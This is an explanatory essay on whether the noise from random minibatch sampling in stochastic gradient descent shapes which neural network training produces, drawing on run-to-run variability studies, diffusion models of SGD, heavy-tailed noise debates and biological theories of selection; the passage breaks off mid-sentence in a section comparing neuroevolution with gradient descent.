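# Is the noise in stochastic gradient descent a cause of what training selects?

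## Stochastic gradient descent and where its noise comes from

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to train a neural network. It changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps, each based on a small random sample of the training data. Each step takes less computation than it would with all the data, but the trained network depends on which examples fell in which sample.

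Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 copies of a small image classifier from the same starting parameters on the same images, and varied only the order of the images. The copies' accuracy was close to 90%, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point, but two copies gave different answers on an average of 10.6% of the test images.

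One can say that the random order selected which network came out, since another order would have given another network. One can also say that each step followed mechanically from the one before, and that "noise" is only a word for details nobody tracked, so it can't select anything. Much of this disagreement is about what "noise" and "select" mean, and "noise" is easier to define.

### A single update

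The network's parameters together form a vector, θ. The loss on a training example measures how wrong the network's output is, and training aims to make the average loss over the training data small. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Subtracting a small enough multiple of the gradient from θ therefore lowers the loss. The multiplier is the learning rate, η.

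Full-batch training computes the gradient over all N training examples at every step. SGD computes it over a minibatch, a random sample of B examples, where B is the batch size. If g_B is the average gradient over the minibatch, the update is

θ′ = θ − ηg_B

In practice, a training program usually shuffles the data, splits it into minibatches and works through them in turn. One full pass is an epoch. Summers and Dinneen trained on 50,000 images in batches of 512 for 500 epochs, which comes to about 98 updates per epoch and nearly 49,000 in all. Language models use larger batches. The Pythia models, a family of small open language models that researchers use to study training, were trained with 143,000 updates, each on 1,024 passages of text.

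Researchers hold back some examples as test data to measure generalisation, which is how well the network does on data it did not train on. A large network can usually fit its training data in many different ways, so low training loss does not determine which network training will produce or how well that network will generalise.

Now write g for the gradient on all the training data. Minibatch noise is the difference g_B − g, and the update splits into two parts:

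θ′ = θ − ηg − η(g_B − g)

Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, write SGD in this form. The middle term is the step that full-batch training would take from the same θ, and the last term is the noise, which is everything that sampling adds. The noise is random because the program draws the batch at random, and it averages to zero over all the batches the program could have drawn. It doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Someone who knows which examples are in the batch can compute the noise exactly, but that doesn't make it smaller.

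### Four examples, six batches

Suppose a network has one parameter, currently θ = 2, and four training examples whose gradients there are 4, 1, −1 and 0. The full gradient is their mean, 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one full-batch step moves θ to 1.9. The gradients differ from their mean by 3, 0, −2 and −1, so their variance is (9 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 3.5.

With a batch size of two there are six possible batches:

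| Gradients in the batch | g_B | Noise, g_B − g | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 1.75 |
| 4, 0 | 2 | +1 | 1.80 |
| 4, −1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 1.85 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.95 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | −1 | 2.00 |
| −1, 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.05 |

The noise averages zero over the six batches, and its variance is 7/6, about 1.17. One batch leaves θ unchanged, and another moves it the wrong way. A batch of four contains every example, so g_B equals g and there is no noise.

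The table also shows how the order of the data affects the result. If an epoch consists of two batches, the second contains the examples the first left out, and its noise at θ = 2 is equal and opposite (+1.5 pairs with −1.5, and +1 with −1). If the gradients stayed the same throughout the epoch, every order would end at θ = 1.8. The order matters because the first batch moves θ, which changes the gradients of the remaining examples before the second batch is used.

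For a batch drawn without repeats, the general rule is

variance of the noise = (σ²/B) × (N − B)/(N − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the individual examples' gradients. Here that gives 3.5/2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.17, as in the table. With many parameters a covariance matrix replaces σ², and the rest of the formula stays as it is. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) draws the useful moral that the noise has two ingredients: the sampling scheme, which contributes only an overall scale, and the spread of the per-example gradients, which fixes the noise's shape. (A sampler that may pick the same example twice drops the last factor, so even a batch of four would have a variance of 0.875.)

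When the dataset is much larger than the batch, the last factor is close to 1 (0.99 for a batch of 512 images out of 50,000) and the two sampling schemes agree, as *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows. The variance then falls roughly as 1/B. The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, so halving the noise takes a batch four times as large.

The update multiplies the gradient noise by the learning rate η, so the variance of the random part of each step is proportional to η²/B, where B is the batch size. Theorists use this quantity to model SGD as a diffusion. Lowering η weakens the random part of the step but also shrinks the full-gradient part. Changing B alone is the cleaner intervention because it affects only the random part.

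### Other randomness in training

Minibatch sampling is one of several sources of randomness in an ordinary training run. The starting parameters are random, data augmentation randomly alters the training examples (for instance by cropping or flipping images), and dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step. Full-batch training removes the randomness from minibatch sampling but not from these other sources.

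These random choices all come from pseudo-random number generators, so a program can repeat them exactly if it starts from the same seed. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) wrote a training program with separate seeds for the starting parameters, the data order and the augmentation. With all three fixed, every run produced the same network.

Hardware is harder to control. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the last digits of the sum depend on the order. Summers and Dinneen found a 0.003% difference in one test of a single operation, and turning off this behaviour slowed training by about 15%. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that runs with the same seeds for the starting parameters and the batches still produced different trained models.

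The effects of these sources on the difference between runs do not add up. Summers and Dinneen measured 10.7% disagreement between pairs of networks when they varied only the starting parameters, 10.6% when they varied only the data order, 10.5% when they varied only the hardware, and 10.7% when they varied everything at once. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount that the computer's number format allows produced nearly as much variability as all the other sources together.

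Jordan repeated this and found that the result depends on the length of training. After 4 epochs, runs that differed only in their starting parameters varied less in accuracy than runs that differed in everything (standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.45 percentage points). After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect to changing one weight. Jordan concludes that almost all the variation comes from the training process itself, which amplifies any small difference.

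Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separate the amplification of small differences from the noise. They treat training as a fixed rule that takes the current parameters and all the sources of randomness, ξ (batches, augmentation, hardware effects), and returns the next parameters. Once ξ is fixed, the starting parameters determine the outcome. They copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly and trained both with the same ξ. Changing a single weight early in training, but not later, was enough to send the two copies to solutions with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them.

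Summers and Dinneen found that runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, and random only afterwards, varied in accuracy almost as much as fully random runs. This need not conflict with the results of Kwok and colleagues, who perturbed training once and looked at where in parameter space the copies ended. Summers and Dinneen's runs received fresh randomness at every step after the first 50 epochs.

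Language models show much the same pattern. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The seed set both the starting parameters and the contents of the batches. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs whose loss spiked suddenly. But agreement on individual answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

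Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how alike two such models are by testing whether a preference passes from one to the other. They gave one model a preference for some animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained the second model on those numbers. When the two models were copies of each other, 97% of the trained models ended up with a stronger preference than every control. When the models shared their starting parameters but had seen their data in a different order, 47% did, and the typical gain among these was much smaller. They also retrained one Pythia model with the original seeds and data order, but on 8 processors instead of 32. The preference passed between the original and its rerun about as weakly as between models with different data orders.

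Tang and colleagues also found an accidental experiment. Three of the released PolyPythias models have the same data order as the original and exactly the same random parameters after the first step, although their starting parameters were supposed to be the only difference. The only difference they identified was a stray first gradient left in the optimiser's running averages. By the end of training, these models were about as far from the original in parameter space as models with a different data order.

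*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares PolyPythias runs and suggests that data order may matter somewhat more than starting parameters. If the comparison used those checkpoints, it did not really vary the starting parameters. This problem would not affect the paper's other result, that models with different data orders go through the same broad stages of learning from different kinds of text.

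So the 10.6% disagreement at the start is real, but it is weak evidence that minibatch noise in particular selects anything, because a rounding error causes about as much disagreement.

### Three roles for noise

"Noise helps to select the network" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Noise might supply variants from which something else selects. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, where noise made the training runs differ and the experimenters' stopping rule selected among them. They fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds for the data order and for the final layer's starting weights. Some data orders were consistently better than others on a given dataset, and stopping some runs early gave better expected performance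 for the same computing budget.

How much training runs differ in real quality varies a lot from one case to another. Jordan split the test images into two halves and took the quarter of the 64-epoch image classifiers that did best on one half. On the other half, they beat the average by only 0.02%, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with those particular images. The smaller version of BERT gave a similar result on the one task Jordan tried. Runs of the larger version did differ in real quality, with an estimated standard deviation of about two percentage points.

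Noise might also move the network around without regard to quality, much as genetic drift changes a population without regard to fitness. Jordan's image classifiers fit this description well, since they disagree about individual images but are nearly equal in accuracy on new ones. However, the runs would also be nearly equal if noise pushed them all towards the same good kind of solution. Comparing noisy runs with one another can't reveal an effect they all share, so one has to compare them with runs that have less noise, or none.

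The strongest claim is that the noise makes training leave some solutions and stay at others. It could do this even though it averages zero, because the amount of noise depends on where the network is. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) separates the random choice of examples, which works the same way at every θ, from the resulting error in the gradient, which does not. If the four gradients in the worked example had all been 1, the same six draws would have produced no noise. A network will therefore stay more or less put at a solution where the examples' gradients agree, but may leave one where they conflict, because it undergoes large random changes there. Mori and Ueda write that "only minima around which the SGD noise is weak enough survive". They expect such minima to reflect features that the examples have in common, and so to generalise better, but they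 call this an intuitive argument and say that a solid theoretical explanation is lacking.

In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) found that more noise improved test performance in some training regimes and worsened it in others. They doubt that this is because noise pulls the network towards particular minima. They propose that the network takes longer to fit all its training data when there is more noise, and that its weights grow larger in the meantime. If so, noise can change how well a network generalises without discriminating between solutions in Mori and Ueda's sense.

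## Noise as a term in a mathematical model

The computer averages the gradients of the examples it draws and never adds noise to them. In the four-example network, a program that draws the examples with gradients 4 and 1 averages them to 2.5 and subtracts 0.25 from θ, without computing the full gradient, 1, or the error, +1.5. A theorist who knows all four gradients can write 2.5 as 1 + 1.5, but doing so doesn't change the step. On this reading, noise is part of the description of training, and looking for its effects in the network is a mistake.

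One can in fact describe SGD exactly without mentioning noise. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, does so one step at a time. For ordinary SGD with one parameter, pick any reference value u. Then

½(θ′ − u)² = ½(θ − u)² − ηg_B(θ − u) + ½η²g_B²

The only gradient in this equality is the one the program computed. With u = 1 and the batch above, both sides are 0.281. The equality is classical, as Balsubramani says. The new part is interpreting its terms as amounts of information and measuring them in real training runs.

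The split also depends on what the theorist compares the minibatch gradient with. In *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024) model SGD relative to both the loss on a finite training set and the loss on the population the data came from. Even the full-batch gradient differs from the population gradient, because the training set is also a sample.

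Still, once the theorist chooses the training set as the reference, g has a definite value at every θ, and experimenters can change the size of g_B − g without computing g. Mori and Ueda draw two independent minibatches, B and B′, and use the gradient αg_B + (1 − α)g_B′, with α greater than 1. The weights add up to 1, so the average step stays the same, but the variance of the noise is multiplied by α² + (1 − α)², which is 5 when α = 2.

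### From steps to continuous motion

Most theories of SGD noise go further than splitting the update. They replace the jumps of training with continuous motion, and the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, give the usual equation:

dθ = −∇L(θ)dt + (ηΣ(θ))^½ dW

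L is the average training loss, ∇L is its gradient (the g of the earlier formulas), and Σ(θ) is the covariance of the minibatch noise at θ. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any stretch of time is Gaussian, with variance equal to the length of the stretch. One SGD step corresponds to a time of η. In that time the first term moves θ by about −ηg, and the second adds variance of η × ηΣ = η²Σ. These are the mean and variance of an SGD step, and the model leaves out every other feature of the batches.

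With one parameter and noise of constant variance σ²/B, the equation becomes

dθ = −L′(θ)dt + √(ησ²/B) dW

Imagine a great many runs at once, and let p(θ) be their density at θ. The slope of the loss carries runs downhill in proportion to L′p. The random motion carries them from crowded places to sparse ones, in proportion to p′ times half the variance added per unit of time, which is ησ²/(2B). The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

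L′(θ)p(θ) + (ησ²/2B)p′(θ) = 0

The solution is

p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T), with T = ησ²/(2B)

This is the Gibbs distribution, which in physics describes particles with energy L at temperature T, so T is the effective temperature of SGD. At T = 0.05, the density of runs at a point with loss 0.1 above the minimum is 0.14 times the density at the minimum. Doubling the batch size halves T, which lowers this ratio to 0.02.

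T depends on η/B, whereas the variance of a single step depends on η²/B, because one unit of the model's time contains 1/η steps. Mori and Ueda point out that some authors take the strength of the noise to be proportional to η/√B and others to √(η/B), so the amount of noise depends partly on a theorist's choice. The formula for T also motivates the linear scaling rule, a rule of thumb for large batches that multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size.

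A single temperature requires noise that is the same everywhere and in every direction. If T varies with θ, the Gibbs formula fails. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) assumes a constant noise covariance, and justifies this for runs that stay in a small region around a minimum. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) reports that gradient variance differs between directions according to a power law, so a few directions account for much of the variance. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) recounts Chaudhari and Soatto's result that, with many parameters, the Gibbs distribution has the training loss in its exponent only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

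*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) also uses thermodynamics, but without a simple formula for temperature. It treats training at a fixed learning rate as minimising U − TS, where U is the expected training loss, T is the temperature, and S is the entropy, a measure of how widely the parameters spread. T is an increasing function of the learning rate, chosen so that the measured values of U and S fit this description. This may summarise well where training settles, but T is fitted to measurements and has not been derived from the sampling of batches.

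### Testing the model on a quadratic loss

Take the loss L = ½hθ², where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The full gradient is hθ, so an SGD step is

θ′ = (1 − ηh)θ − ηε

where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ²/B. After many steps the variance of θ settles at a value V that a further step leaves unchanged:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B

V = ησ²/(Bh(2 − ηh))

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive this along with versions for many parameters, for momentum and for Adam. They need the noise to have a finite, settled covariance, but it doesn't have to be Gaussian. The continuous model gives T/h, or ησ²/(2Bh). With h = 1 and σ²/B = 1, the two compare as follows:

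| Learning rate η | Exact variance | Continuous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 19.0 | 0.95 |

The error comes from treating discrete steps as continuous motion. Without noise, a step at η = 1.5 multiplies θ by −0.5, so θ crosses the minimum, whereas continuous motion would approach the minimum and never cross it. Above η = 2, SGD diverges even without noise, yet the continuous model still gives a modest variance. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* derives the corresponding limit on the learning rate for many parameters, which is set by the largest curvature. A learning rate can therefore be small for most directions but large for the one with the largest curvature.

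The error can also change the shape of the spread. Theorists often assume that the noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature h, so that σ²/B = ah for some constant a (Liu and colleagues call this "somewhat crude"). The continuous model then gives the same variance, ηa/2, in every direction. The exact variance is ηa/(2 − ηh), which is larger in steeper directions.

### When the equation tracks real training

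*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the continuous equation is a "weak" approximation of SGD, meaning that it approximates the distribution of runs but not necessarily any single run. Up to a fixed time, the average of any suitably smooth function of the parameters over many SGD runs differs from its average over many paths of the equation by at most a constant times η.

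It also leaves open how small the learning rate η has to be. Li and colleagues say that the proof needs unrealistically small learning rates. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) points out that if the noise covariance stays bounded as η shrinks, the simplest valid model of SGD is dθ = −∇L dt, which has no noise term. So the fact that a model is formally valid in the limit of small steps doesn't show whether noise matters at the learning rates people use.

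Li and colleagues tested the approximation by making SGD's steps smaller without changing the continuous equation. They divided the learning rate by a number l and multiplied the noise covariance by l, using a weighted pair of minibatches as Mori and Ueda did. The equation stays the same because (η/l) × lΣ = ηΣ. At l = 1 the method is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it approaches the equation. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves stayed close to SGD's as l rose to 32. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, which give the same ratio η/B, they settled on a curve different from SGD's.

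For networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, Li and colleagues prove that the equation must fail when the noise is too weak relative to the gradient. This explains why it failed at the larger batch size, where the noise was weaker and the steps were longer.

### Gaussian or heavy-tailed noise

Researchers usually assume the noise is Gaussian because of the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities with finite variance is roughly Gaussian. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, doubted that the theorem applies to this noise. They modelled it with α-stable distributions, which have a tail index α between 0 and 2. The distribution is Gaussian when α is 2, but for smaller α it has infinite variance and is dominated by rare, enormous values.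 For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 they estimated α at 1.1 to 1.2, and larger batches hardly changed the estimates.

If Şimşekli and colleagues are right that the noise is heavy-tailed, a Gaussian model misdescribes how SGD leaves a basin in the loss. Gaussian noise has to push the network uphill, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the basin's walls. Heavy-tailed noise can throw the network out in one jump, so the time depends on the basin's width instead. Şimşekli and colleagues offer this as a reason why SGD tends to settle in wide minima.

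Gradient noise cannot literally have infinite variance. A finite training set has a finite number of possible batches, so the error at any given θ has a maximum size. An α-stable distribution can therefore at best describe the noise over some range of sizes.

Another explanation for the low estimates of α is that Şimşekli and colleagues pooled the noise of all parameters and all batches before estimating α. If 99 parameters have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and one has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100, the pooled noise will look heavy-tailed although no parameter has heavy-tailed noise. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* examined variation across parameters and across minibatches separately. It found heavy tails across parameters, but often Gaussian-like tails across minibatches, which is where minibatch noise comes from.

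*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) objects that the estimator assumes the noise is α-stable and estimates only how heavy the tail is. Li and colleagues prove that the method can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. These replies seriously weaken the evidence for infinite-variance noise, but they don't show that the noise is always Gaussian. Mori and Ueda cite work in which the noise at moderate batch sizes looked Gaussian only early in training.

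Heavy tails can also arise in the parameters when the noise has finite variance. In *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020), Gaussian noise whose variance depends on θ gives the parameters a power-law distribution. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) illustrates the effect with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large parameters. Each minibatch multiplies the parameter by a random factor, and a run of large factors moves it far from its typical values. In a simulation of ten million steps, the estimated tail exponent was 2.95, compared with a theoretical value of 2.90. Even with that many steps, a statistical test could not rule out a log-normal distribution, which has a lighter tail.

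To test whether the shape of the noise affects the trained network, Li and colleagues wrote a program that computes the full gradient at every step and adds Gaussian noise with the same covariance as minibatch noise. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for the full gradient alone. Replacing minibatch noise with Gaussian noise therefore made almost no difference. All three methods used the same learning rate, however, so the 14-point gap between training with and without noise may partly reflect a learning rate that suits full-batch training badly.

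Mori and Ueda found that batches of 5,000 with amplified noise beat the best ordinary batch size on three image tasks. They suggest that the noise of small batches harms generalisation because it is less Gaussian. But the gains were only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, no more than about the standard deviation between runs.

Researchers have also used heavy tails to explain why Adam usually beats SGD on language models. Adam is an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and they suggest that this protects it from the extreme gradients that text produces. If so, larger batches, which have less noise, should help SGD catch up. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) found the opposite. When training a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens (pieces of text), tuned SGD with momentum came close to Adam at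 a batch size of 64 but fell well behind at 1,024.

The larger batch allowed only a sixteenth as many steps, so Srećković and colleagues varied the number of steps separately. SGD caught up with Adam as training went on, and they conclude that large batches slow SGD but don't prevent it from matching Adam. In small-batch runs with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, SGD overtook Adam. The gap between SGD and Adam shrinks as the noise grows, which heavy-tailed noise can't easily explain.

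### Whether the noise is random

A seed fixes every batch in a run, so whether the noise is random depends on what "random" means. Pence, in *The conflation of “chance” in evolution*, separates four meanings of "chance": a random sequence, unpredictability, causal indeterminism and a probabilistic causal process. Minibatch sampling fits some of these meanings but not others.

Randomness in the strict sense is a property of a sequence, whatever produced it. On Kolmogorov's definition, roughly, a long sequence is random if no much shorter program can print it. The order of a model's training data fails this test. For a Pythia run, a short program with one seed can generate the entire order of about 146 million entries. Programmers design pseudo-random generators to pass weaker statistical tests, such as producing every value about equally often.

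Whether someone can predict the next batch depends on whether they have the seed and the program. Pence classes this kind of unpredictability as subjective chance and warns against inferring objective chance from it, because a deterministic system may be chaotic and so very hard to predict. Training is a good example, because a tiny change to one weight can greatly alter the result.

Causal indeterminism would mean that the same state of the random number generator could lead to different batches. Pseudo-random generators exclude this by design. Rounding on graphics processors may still differ from run to run, but it doesn't affect which examples are chosen.

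A probabilistic causal process is the best fit. Pence describes a coin-flipping device in a fully deterministic universe. An observer with enough information could predict how each coin will land, but the device's mechanism and range of launch speeds still give heads a probability of one half. The same goes for a program that shuffles data. Because of how the shuffling code works, each of the six possible batches in the four-example network comes first about one time in six over many seeds, whether or not anyone knows it.

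Pence holds that such facts are true of the device even if it flips only one coin, so a single run from a single seed can qualify too. The case is harder if a researcher saves the order of the examples to a file, deletes the shuffling code and trains from the file. No chance process operates during this training, yet g_B − g has the same value at every step as before, and the network comes out the same if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. A minibatch gradient has an error whenever the batch's average gradient differs from the full one, whether or not the batch was chosen by chance, though chance explains why the errors have the statistics they do.

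### Effects without a noise model

The noise term is an idealisation, and often a poor one, but that doesn't make the effects theorists credit to it artefacts. In the quadratic example at η = 1.5, the continuous model underestimates the variance by a factor of four. The exact variance is 3 with minibatches and 0 with the full gradient. This is a difference between two programs, so it doesn't depend on which noise model a theorist prefers. Whether it makes the noise a cause is a further question.

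A correct prediction doesn't show that the model is accurate either. Li and colleagues construct a case in which the linear scaling rule, which the model predicts, works at every learning rate and batch size, although SGD never behaves like the continuous equation.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive effects of minibatch sampling without a stochastic differential equation. They assume no particular distribution for the noise. Nor do they treat successive batches as independent, because a shuffled epoch uses each example once. Instead they average the update over every possible order of the examples. For SGD with momentum, in which each step includes a fading sum of past gradients, the average update near the end of an epoch approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss:

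L + [ηβ/(2(1 − β)²)]‖g‖² + [ηβ/(2(1 − β²))](v/B)

Here β sets how slowly past gradients fade, and v is the variance of the individual examples' gradients, summed over all parameters. At the common setting β = 0.9, the two coefficients are 45η and about 2.4η. The middle term also appears in full-batch training. The last term comes from the sampling and penalises parameter settings at which the examples' gradients differ. Averaging has removed the randomness from the formula, but an effect of using minibatches remains.

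In Adam, β₁ controls the memory of past gradients and β₂ controls the memory of their squares. Cattaneo and Shigida predict that with large batches, a longer memory of the squares steers training towards sharper regions, where the loss rises steeply, and that with small batches, minibatch noise reverses this effect. They expect the switch at a batch size that depends on how large the noise is relative to the gradient. They report that small language models trained repeatedly on the same data, and a larger one trained in a single pass, behaved broadly as predicted.

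## Selection, and whether gradient descent is a case of it

Biologists have conditions for natural selection, so one can check training against them. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin's 1985 version, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, makes the conditions necessary as well as sufficient.

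A single SGD run doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, because it has no population and nothing in it reproduces. At θ = 2 the four-example network has six possible next values, from 1.75 to 2.05, but the program computes only one and overwrites the old θ with it, so the six values never compete. Lewontin's heredity condition requires a correlation across many parents and their offspring. The new θ resembles the old one, somewhat like heredity, but a run has only one "parent" at a time.

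If gradient descent is a case of selection, the population may be inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies the weight patterns that reduce the error and diminishes the others. But this differs from selection in a population, where a type with frequency q and relative fitness w changes its frequency by q(w − 1). A type with frequency zero therefore stays at zero, however fit it would have been. The gradient changes weights without copying them, and it can move a weight away from zero or turn a positive weight negative.

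One could also treat many training runs as the population. A researcher who keeps only the best networks, as in the BERT experiment, selects among them, but no network produces copies of itself, and the selection doesn't change how each network was trained.

### Selection without a population

Lewontin's conditions also exclude some living systems that seem to adapt. An aspen grove can spread for thousands of years by cloning itself, and there is only one Earth, which has no daughter planets. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes a broader process that covers such cases and includes natural selection as a special case. A system has features, and the values of its features at a given moment are its state. The system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

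- its features vary randomly over time (random variation);
- some states last longer than others (differential persistence);
- the current state lasts about as long as recent states did (memory).

The persistence of a state is the time the system takes to change from it by some fixed amount. The more persistent the state a change leads to, the longer the next change takes to come. An observer who looks at a random moment will therefore tend to find the system in a persistent state.

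Arthur's main example, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Karen Neander, is a combination lock with L wheels, each carrying b letters. The aim is to reach a target phrase by spinning the wheels at random. A random search spins every wheel at every step. A cumulative search leaves a wheel alone once it shows the right letter, and respins each wrong wheel with probability μ. The chance that a wrong wheel comes right in one step is then p = μ/b. For Dawkins's phrase of 23 letters, with 26 letters on each wheel and μ = 1, the expected number of steps is:

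| Search | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | b^L | 3.5 × 10³² |
| Cumulative, letters found in a fixed order | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 |
| Cumulative, letters found in any order | about (ln L + 0.577)/p | about 97 |

At one step per second, the random search takes about 10²⁵ years and the slower cumulative search takes about ten minutes. Adding locks hardly helps the random search. A billion random tries can be expected to find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion locks with a billion tries each would reach only about twelve. A single lock with memory does far better, which is why Arthur thinks selection needs no population.

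The lock's memory can also be imperfect, so that correct wheels sometimes come loose and spin again. In the any-order version, Arthur puts the highest tolerable rate of loosening at μ/((b − 1)(L − 1)), which for this lock is once in 550 steps per wheel. Above that rate, Arthur treats the search as effectively random, although the change is gradual, since at exactly that rate the lock would still show the whole phrase about 36% of the time. A cumulative search therefore needs some randomness to find new letters, but too much makes it lose the letters it has.

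### Checking four procedures

Arthur applies the conditions to SGD. The system is the network, its features are its parameters, and its state is their current values. The random choice of examples makes the parameters vary. Gradients are smaller near the optimum, so states there last longer than states far from it. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before. Arthur concludes that SGD performs cumulative selection on the parameters.

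Full-batch training, a random walk and a random search each lack something SGD has, which makes them useful comparisons. A random walk ignores the loss and adds to θ a random step drawn from the same distribution everywhere. A random search draws a completely new θ each time and stops when it finds a good one.

| Procedure | Random variation | Differential persistence | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
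| Full-batch training | no | yes | yes |
| SGD | yes, but partly steered | yes | yes |
| Random walk | yes | no | yes |
| Random search | yes | yes | no |

If selection requires random variation, minibatch noise is what makes SGD a case of it, because full-batch training meets the other two conditions. But this argument that noise matters depends on a very small difference between runs. A run that uses 49,999 of 50,000 images in every batch still has random variation, though the standard deviation of its noise is only about one fifty-thousandth of that of the individual examples' gradients. If every batch also included the last image, the run would no longer count as selection, although it would behave the same for most purposes.

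A state's persistence depends on the size of the steps the network takes there, which can be small even when the loss is high. On a plateau high above any minimum, for example, the gradient is small, so a bad network can persist for a long time. Cumulative selection favours persistent states, so it favours good networks only if persistent states also tend to have low loss.

The noise in SGD also affects persistence. In the four-example network, the average squared minibatch gradient at θ = 2 is 13/6. The full gradient contributes 1 and the noise 7/6, so more than half of the average squared step comes from noise. If the four gradients there were 3, 0, −2 and −1, their mean would be zero and full-batch training would never leave θ = 2. SGD would keep moving because the noise would be as strong as before.

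This suggests a case in which SGD fits Arthur's account much better. Suppose the full gradient is zero throughout some region, but the examples' gradients conflict more in some parts than in others. SGD then moves randomly, with no average direction, and stays longer where the noise is weak, as in Mori and Ueda's argument about minima. This case has random variation, differential persistence and memory, and the differences in persistence come entirely from the noise.

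### The objection from steering

Outside such regions, the gradient determines most of the change. In the lock, random spins are the only source of new letters, so the search stops without them. Without its noise, SGD becomes full-batch training, which still lowers the loss. It is therefore odd to explain the fall in the loss, as one does the lock, by the accumulation of lucky variations.

Arthur anticipates this objection and replies that allowing biased search "seems to do little harm". He compares it to selective breeding. Breeders control how the next generation varies, but breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions, even though nobody calls it natural selection.

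SGD works differently from a breeder, though. A breeder chooses among puppies that already differ, and shapes the next litter by deciding which of them will have offspring. SGD computes a direction from the slope of the loss and moves that way, without trying alternatives and rejecting some. A closer biological parallel would be an engineer who works out which change to a genome would help and then makes it. Arthur does not put much weight on the breeder example, and says it is there mostly to stimulate ideas.

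### Mutation with an acceptance rule

A program that does try alternatives and reject some can still behave much like gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study one that never computes a gradient. It adds an independent Gaussian random number, with mean zero and variance s², to every parameter. If this "mutation" changes the loss by ΔL, the program accepts it with probability

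min(1, exp(−βΔL))

and otherwise goes back to the old parameters. It always accepts improvements, and a larger β makes it stricter about changes for the worse.

With one parameter, it is easy to see where the descent comes from. Suppose the loss rises to the right with slope L′. The program accepts every mutation ε to the left, and accepts a small one to the right with probability of about 1 − βL′ε. If it accepted everything, the moves would cancel on average. It rejects only moves to the right, so the average move is to the left. The mutations to the right account for half of the variance, which gives

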